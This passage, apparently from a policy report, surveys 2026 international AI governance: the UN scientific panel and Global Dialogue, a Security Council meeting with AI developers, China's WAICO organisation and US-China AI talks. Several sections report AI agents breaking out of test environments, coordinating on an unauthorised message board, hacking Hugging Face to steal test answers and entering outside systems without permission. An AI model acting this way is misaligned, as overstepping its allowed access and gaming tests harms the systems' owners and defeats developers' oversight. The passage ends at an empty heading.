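China led the next resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support. It mainly addressed how to help developing countries acquire the infrastructure and skills to use AI. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which fits China's complaints about American controls on chips. Each power could back the other's text with little risk, since both were only recommendations.

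That September, world leaders agreed to create the panel and start the Dialogue, but left the details for later. They did so in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a UN declaration called the Pact for the Future. In December, Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki thanked the United States on Britain's behalf for its leadership on AI governance.

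Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, they issued a first draft in March 2025, and diplomats were on their fifth reading in May. The Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

Donald Trump had been president for seven months by then, but his diplomats did not ask for a vote on the two AI bodies. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that on the same morning the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. A wish to avoid isolation therefore does not fully explain the diplomats' decision. The administration may have thought the AI bodies too weak to be worth opposing, but it changed its mind within six months.

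### What the panel may and may not say

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the panel's membership. The Secretary-General publishes selection criteria, invites applications and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

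More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Each year the panel publishes one report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add shorter briefs on particular themes. It reviews existing research and does not test models itself. The panel could report, for example, that AI agents have escaped from test environments and that few countries require developers to disclose such escapes, but it could not recommend that countries require disclosure.

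The UN's climate science panel works under a similar restriction. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, but they have no such power over the AI panel. This makes it harder for a government to remove a finding it dislikes from the AI panel's reports.

Negotiators also limited both bodies to non-military AI. The panel therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons, although Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "killer robots" in September 2026. The Assembly gave neither body its own budget. UN departments support them from existing resources, and donors can add voluntary contributions.

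### The vote on the members

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

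Paraguay gave no explanation in the debate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a leading Russian state bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one person without withholding support from the other 39.

Many American allies welcomed the panel. Cyprus spoke for the EU and for countries including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

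The American vote had no legal effect on the panel. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, three weeks after Trump's term ends. A president can close an American testing centre or revoke an executive order, but cannot dissolve a body that the General Assembly created.

### The American case against UN governance

The United States objected on grounds of sovereignty. Its representative told the Assembly that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition this century. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the United States also refused to cede authority over AI and called the selection of panel members "nontransparent".

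Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at a Security Council debate in September 2025 (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). A year later he told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He instead offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology, in line with the administration's AI export programme.

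The panel is not allowed even to recommend rules, so the fear of regulation does not apply to it. The worry about drift has more basis. Resolution 79/325 requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold talks in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. That goes further than exchanging views, though the United States could still refuse to agree.

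The complaint about selection also has some merit. The Secretary-General had to publish his criteria, but the resolution did not require him to explain why he preferred these 40 candidates to more than 2,500 others.

The argument about the UN's core missions is less convincing, because AI already affects two of the three that the American representative named. When France brought AI to the Security Council as a matter of peace and security, the United States objected to global governance there too. The administration does not oppose all widely supported non-binding texts, since it endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration nine days after voting against the panel. It could sign that finished text and leave, but the UN bodies are permanent, and it cannot control their agenda or veto their members.

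### The panel's first findings

The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. According to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), the panel's main findings were that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing their risks, and that regions are adopting increasingly different approaches to governance. The panel also discussed the concentration of power in a few technology companies, the lack of capacity in developing countries, and harm to human rights, society and the environment.

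Civil society groups drew attention to two more of its findings in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The findings were that AI can erode people's shared sense of what is real, and that existing liability law may be inadequate to hold multinational companies responsible for harm their AI products cause.

Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, complain that the panel seldom identified the companies and governments behind the harms. The panel can report who did something without recommending a response, so the rule against prescriptions does not explain the omission. Two months later, as the UN's annual session opened in September, the panel did report this kind of detail in a brief on AI agents. The brief, summarised in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), describes how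 agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The brief may prove more useful than the annual report. About two months after the incident, it gave ministries that cannot investigate such incidents themselves an account from scientists who answer to neither OpenAI nor the American government.

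### Two days in Geneva

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs had earlier reported 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The reason for the difference is unclear. Both country counts exceed the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but attending a meeting commits a government to even less than endorsing a text.

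Guterres opened the meeting by warning that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or consent, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. Participants then discussed four themes: opportunities, unequal access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. They adopted no declaration, and the co-chairs wrote a summary instead. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging. The right-hand column is a judgement on what governments would still have to settle.

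| Area | What the co-chairs observed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access | Which risks are too great |
| Divides | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment is essential | Who pays |
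| Human rights | Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need consideration throughout an AI system's life | Which uses to prohibit |
| Cooperation | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together | Which rules to share |

None of the four areas covers testing or controlling advanced models, although safe AI was one of the themes. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after the Dialogue closed.

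The co-chairs' summary gives human rights more prominence than the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention them. But the area of convergence is only to "consider" human rights, which is much weaker than the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution to stop using systems that violate them. Before the summary came out, five civil society coalitions asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on specific uses, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and AI that makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build. The coalitions based their request on the 2024 resolution, so they were asking for more detail on a principle that governments had already accepted.

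The coalitions also found that speakers addressed rights unevenly across the themes. Women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation, and civil society had few chances to talk directly with governments. The coalitions proposed some simple remedies, such as help with visas for participants from developing countries and two weeks' notice of changes to a panel.

More fundamentally, Aneja and Gupta argue that the organisers assumed more access to AI is always good for poor countries, without asking who profits or whether the technology works in development projects. They add that researchers and campaigners had documented most of the harms long before Geneva, so discussing them again achieves little unless someone acts on it. They want the next Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from harms with ample evidence, and to give regulators practical tools to address those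 harms, such as disclosure requirements and standards for government purchasing.

They also note that delegates hardly discussed war or domestic surveillance. The Assembly had excluded military AI, but not surveillance by police or other civilian agencies. Surveillance was probably too awkward to discuss, since 163 countries sent delegations and many of their governments use such systems.

The Dialogue did better on participation. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, took little or no part. Aneja and Gupta think a forum that Washington does not dominate has room for other countries' views, but they doubt that it can work well without a state whose policies influence so many others.

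### The human rights chief's letter

Unlike the panel, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, can make recommendations. According to Stanciuc (2026), *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, Türk told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and he called for international red lines.

A week later, on 14 September, he sent an open letter to states and AI developers. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" to address existing harms or to prevent advanced models from getting around human safeguards. AFP's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change". Six days before the letter, a researcher,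 Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Türk cannot compel anyone to respond to him. But he treated loss of control as a human rights problem, whereas the co-chairs in Geneva had linked rights mainly to protecting children. A government that cares little about frontier models but a lot about its human rights record may find this argument harder to ignore.

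### The Security Council hears the developers

France, which held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026, called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explains why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered another company's systems without permission, although they were supposed to have no internet access. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every such incident.

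On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database in June. The Australian government learned of it only months later, according to a headline in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

The Council had discussed AI before, but never specifically the safety of increasingly capable systems. Bengio spoke first. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he called for the licensing of frontier AI, which his panel could not have recommended in a report. He also rejected the developers' argument that they would slow down but competition leaves them no choice, telling the Council that they can slow down.

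Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke after him. The table is based on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), with Bengio's call for licensing added.

| Speaker | On incidents | On standards and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism | Licences for frontier AI; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
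| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and classification; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; no system without strong evidence that people can keep it safe |
| Amodei | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; common tests; ways for states to verify commitments |
| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of complete records of what an agent did | More open-source AI, to spread control more widely |

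All four wanted better reporting of incidents. Amodei's proposal on verification deals most directly with the rivalry between states. His proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would add less, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits states from developing them. But that convention has no inspectors, so the ban would need the verification he also proposed.

The companies' appeals deserve some scepticism. Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, but his company and Amodei's were making those decisions at the time. Common global rules would also bind their competitors. Still, both men asked for outside checks on their own products, and two months later both companies announced new limits on their work.

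### How the permanent members answered

France and Britain wanted common rules. Barrot argued that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand and control them, and compared the task to regulating nuclear energy. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of the British G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He did not propose that the Security Council write the standards.

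The United States opposed new global constraints on AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Kratsios did not see concern about control as a reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and wanted technology companies to accept public regulation. Without naming the United States, he warned against powers that seek "digital hegemony" and cliques that force countries to take sides. He also promoted open-source models, the approach of many Chinese developers. Delangue had just given an example that supported his case, describing how Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model was less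 restricted than comparable American tools, as Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must stay in control of AI but wanted each state to decide how, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He added that any international dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus. This would leave out the companies that know most about the incidents and let any single country block an agreement.

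Russia and the United States both insisted on national control, for different reasons. Each can veto a Security Council resolution, so one that created a global regulator would have had no chance of passing.

### What universal membership gains and costs

The main benefit of the panel and the Dialogue is that countries without frontier developers can influence the agenda and get independent evidence. Only ten governments belong to the network of safety institutes, and most others cannot examine an advanced model. In the general debate of September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five in 2022, so demand for such evidence is high.

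A universal body is also harder for one government to weaken. The panel kept working after the United States voted against its members, whereas the United States stopped contributing to the safety institutes' joint tests within months of Trump's return to office. Because a recorded vote forces governments to take a public position, the count of 117 to two is better evidence of support than a summit's list of endorsers.

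The UN process is slow, and its results are imprecise. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams and cannot keep up with AI. Almost 17 months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the appointment of the panel, and the first Dialogue met nearly five months after that. The G7 produced its code of conduct much faster. To satisfy everyone, UN negotiators left out military AI and kept the panel from making recommendations. The co-chairs could record agreement only on very general points.

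Deliberation can still help where countries mainly need to use the same terms. The panel could compare existing definitions of an AI incident, and governments could adopt one at the second Dialogue. Countries could then write that definition into their laws, as they did with the OECD's definition of an AI system. But a shared definition would not have been enough to alert Australia to the intrusion in June. A government with authority over OpenAI would have to require the company to report such incidents, and the United States has the most authority over it.

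The Security Council could go further if its permanent members agreed. In 2004 it required every state to ban non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could apply the same approach to groups that use AI to develop biological weapons, without creating the kind of new body Kratsios opposes. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, judged that the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been excluded.

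The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must seek the "common understandings" on governance, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session beginning that September. At that review, governments can decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms.

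## China's governance proposals and its planned world AI organisation

China's ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI was "a shared asset for all humanity", repeating a position his government had held for three years. Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after Donald Trump's advisers published their own action plan. Both Chinese texts are policy statements that do not bind any government, including China's.

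China calls AI "an international public good" in its Action Plan, which Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints in full. The plan adds practical tasks, such as shared risk testing and support for open-source AI, to the 2023 principles. The table covers the four main principles in the two texts, and its right-hand column is a judgement on what each would require in practice.

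| Principle | What China asks for | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to | Foreign developers would follow local rules, including rules on censorship |
| Equal access | Every country may develop and use AI, without barriers from monopolies or coercive measures | The United States would lift its controls on advanced chips |
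| Human control | People keep control of AI, and governments assess systems by level of risk | Developers would test more, but China set no threshold for stopping |
| A central role for the UN | Governments agree on rules in a forum where every state has a voice | The G7 and the OECD would lose influence |

Only the third principle concerns the safety of the models themselves, and sovereignty limits how far it can be applied. In a paper for a UN cybersecurity meeting in July 2026, China repeated that all countries may "independently choose their paths" in technology, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). If countries have that right, no state can insist that another state's developers test a dangerous model before releasing it.

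### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation on 26 July 2025, in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that details were still sparse late that year. Before the signing ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

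Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its seat. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not part of the UN. The agreement is a treaty that sets up the organisation but does not regulate the conduct of AI developers.

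SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO's Council will take decisions and its Secretariat will carry them out. Any state can join. WAICO's three priorities are to train people and share technology, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions.

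The agreement lists safe AI among its aims, but none of the three priorities involves testing frontier models or inspecting their developers, so WAICO looks more like a development agency with a standards office than the network of AI safety institutes.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined by early August |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
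| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 countries have nearly half the world's land and people. China alone accounts for at least a third of that population. A 38th country had joined by mid-August. No G7 or EU country is a member, and neither is India.

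Several members also belong to Western-led groups, and so far joining WAICO has not meant leaving them. Brazil has adhered to the OECD principles since 2019, Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's treaty.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. China was the first member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, and WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. China ratified less than four months after the signing, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty took 20 months to receive its first ratification. Approvals by Brazil or Indonesia would be better evidence of WAICO's prospects than China's quick ratification, because China proposed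 the organisation and will host it, and its legislature does not defy the party leadership.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. In his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he made four general points: countries should keep AI open and share it, keep it secure and under human control, protect cultural diversity, and build a global framework by consensus, with an important role for the UN. He asked governments to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which is how China describes American export controls.

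Xi's offers to developing countries were more specific. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminars and help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. It will also develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. By 2031, outsiders will be able to check whether China has delivered these numbers. The training offer is small, averaging seven or eight places a year for each of more than 130 developing countries.

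In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research body, writes that Xi's speech contained his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", but they have also used the word to mean political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati doubts that the speech alone shows concern about models whose goals differ from their developers'. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, sees a modest shift in the speech, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. She links the change to China's progress in AI, since a country whose models are close to the frontier has more reason to worry about them.

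China's state planning agency also published an eight-point plan that week for cooperation on AI development, and its internet regulator issued an initiative on governing AI agents, with a section on respecting different national approaches.

### How other governments responded

The warmest reactions came from attendees. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading international institution. Xinhua is a state agency and has an incentive to select praise, but nine countries joined within about a month, which is independent evidence of interest.

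The United States treated the organisation as a rival. Stanciuc reports that in August American officials were drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Such a demand would be hardest on countries like Kenya, which has ties to both. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump also opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination on its security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*.

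### What China requires of its own developers

China regulates the uses of AI more strictly than the US federal government does, but compliance with most of its texts on frontier risk is voluntary.

| Instrument | Force | What it does about frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI services (2023) | Binding; the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, leads enforcement | Little. They mainly concern content, data and the registration of public services |
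| Revised Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Binding, but its AI clause creates no new duties | Signals official attention to safety |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised yearly) | Guidance from TC260, a national standards committee | Describes risks such as the misuse of open models and suggests responses |
| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Guidance from a standards body | Mention frontier risks briefly |
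| Industry safety commitments | Voluntary promises by companies | Since 2025, slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the Cyberspace Administration has deliberately not hurried to write new binding rules since those on generative AI, and has kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, chairs the committee's group on AI safety, and one of the vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for it to anticipate frontier risks and explore mutual recognition of test results with other countries, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Mutual recognition would let a foreign regulator rely on a Chinese test without repeating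 it.

The guidance can lack detail. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, welcomed the second version of the framework for acknowledging that people could misuse open-source models. But the framework proposed only that assessment of how flaws spread from such models "should be strengthened", and gave no test for whether a developer had met that standard. TC260 published a third version in September 2026.

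Chinese developers have a mixed record on AI safety. By December 2025, none of the three companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the framework they promised. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, did not join the second round of domestic commitments that year, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Shanghai AI Lab did better, publishing a strategy for reducing frontier risks and the results of its own tests.

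China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* questioned the association's domestic mandate, relationship with government bodies and ability to test models. The association appears to have been set up mainly to talk to foreign institutes.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in September 2026 the regulator drew attention to loss of control and to AI's potential role in biological threats. That year, Zhipu, one of the Seoul signatories, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance created a safety department, and Moonshot AI restricted its Kimi models' help with cyberattacks. Legal scholars also drafted AI laws, but these drafts have no legal force. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may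 publish.

### Does China do what it asks of others?

China asks other governments for roughly the same measures on human control that it is developing at home, but its guidance is further along than its laws. Xi told his foreign guests to put laws and regulations in place, yet Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath most applications. China has no equivalent of California's duty to publish a safety framework, but it has more control over its companies and could stop a release with a phone call.

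China's record on equal access is mixed. Chinese developers give away many of their best models, which supports the claim that China shares AI more freely than the United States. From June 2026, however, officials led by the Ministry of Commerce met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping future top models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. These discussions were under way when Xi, speaking in Shanghai, objected to American controls. China introduced new controls by October, though Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

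Such limits may have a good safety reason, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. But the United States makes the same argument for restricting exports, and China has not explained how to tell a control that protects everyone from one that "overstretches" national security.

### An offer to outsiders, or a bid for influence

Many governments have good reason to want what China is offering. No developing country helped write the G7 code, and the network of safety institutes has only one African member. The American ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave them another reason. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that China's promise to protect countries from exclusion matters wherever there is no frontier developer, which is most of the world. An opinion piece on a Chinese state website, *Why China's AI vision is winning the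 Global South* (2026), makes the same case from Beijing's side and treats access as the real test of a technology.

Other analysts emphasise what China gains. In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer calls WAICO a way of moving developing countries onto China's AI stack, its combination of chips, cloud services and models. In a later commentary, Schaefer describes a decade-long contest over whose stack the developing world will use and who will set the rules. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, sees open models as a way for China to get around chip bans, build up its own chip industry and carry its technical standards abroad. Tech Policy Press points out that chip controls also make giving models away more attractive, because a company short of chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own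 hardware.

Suppose Zambia's health ministry builds a tool for rural clinics on a Chinese open model. The ministry pays no licence fee and keeps patients' data on its own servers. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off the copy it has downloaded, which is an advantage over the American models that became unavailable in June. But the ministry's engineers learn Chinese tools, and the next version may run best on Chinese chips or reach Zambia only if China's Ministry of Commerce approves. After five years, changing suppliers would be expensive. A writer in Lawfare argues that a model's position compounds over time once other people build on it, although users hedge too carefully for one country to win outright.

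Zambia's example fits both accounts, because an offer can help the recipient and also make it dependent. The United States is attempting something similar with its AI export programme. China differs in giving its customers seats in an organisation, though how much influence those seats carry depends on the Council. If members can reject a Chinese proposal on technical standards, or adopt one that works equally well with American and European systems, WAICO will have given them a say they lack elsewhere. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will produce that pluralism or simply spread Chinese standards, given that most members have limited technical capacity. Members without engineers who can assess a draft standard will probably vote for China's.

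## Talks between the United States and China

China founded WAICO without the United States, but it also deals with Washington directly. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met once, then the talks lapsed for more than two years until Donald Trump and Xi revived them in 2026. The results so far are political commitments, most of them officially recorded only in each government's own summary.

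### One round in Geneva and a pledge in Lima

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after their governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The White House reported that the two leaders wanted government talks to address the risks of advanced AI. Envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for talks that SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* had described as an opening exchange of views. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology.

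The meeting produced no joint statement, joint project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans called it "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the outcomes of the talks modest.

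Biden and Xi made the most specific promise on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries. The State Department had dropped a similar passage from its declaration on military AI a year earlier, so the Lima statement restored a commitment the United States had given up and added China's agreement.

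The pledge covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system reads satellite data and warns a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. The president still decides whether to fire back, but has little information beyond the system's warning. Neither government offered the other a way to check how its nuclear forces use AI.

### Two years without official talks

Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and Trump did not continue the Geneva talks. Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025 but did not restart them. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue, given how fast the technology was moving.

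Researchers kept some contact going through an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant, said the dialogue rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 documents from the two countries and found overlapping concerns about the reliability and transparency of AI systems. This overlap is useful for choosing an agenda, but the two governments could still refuse to discuss their own systems.

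Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By July, officials were planning talks for September, before Xi's return visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) expected them to be the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

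Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer discussed both trade and AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China Daily's report that day, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade and covers AI in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

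This arrangement gives the AI talks a channel that already holds frequent meetings, and two negotiators with direct access to their leaders. It also ties the talks to tariffs. The American testing centre and China's internet regulator would normally handle the technical questions, in which a trade delegation has little expertise.

### What the two governments announced in September

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government published its own list of results. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

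| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks** | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits |
| **Next round** | "By November 2026" | In November |
| **Incidents** | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The two lists match closely, which is good evidence that the leaders agreed on these points. However, the White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's term for all AI, while the Chinese version kept "artificial intelligence".

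China's foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders.

Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command. China's summary mentioned neither subject.

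### How an incident channel would work

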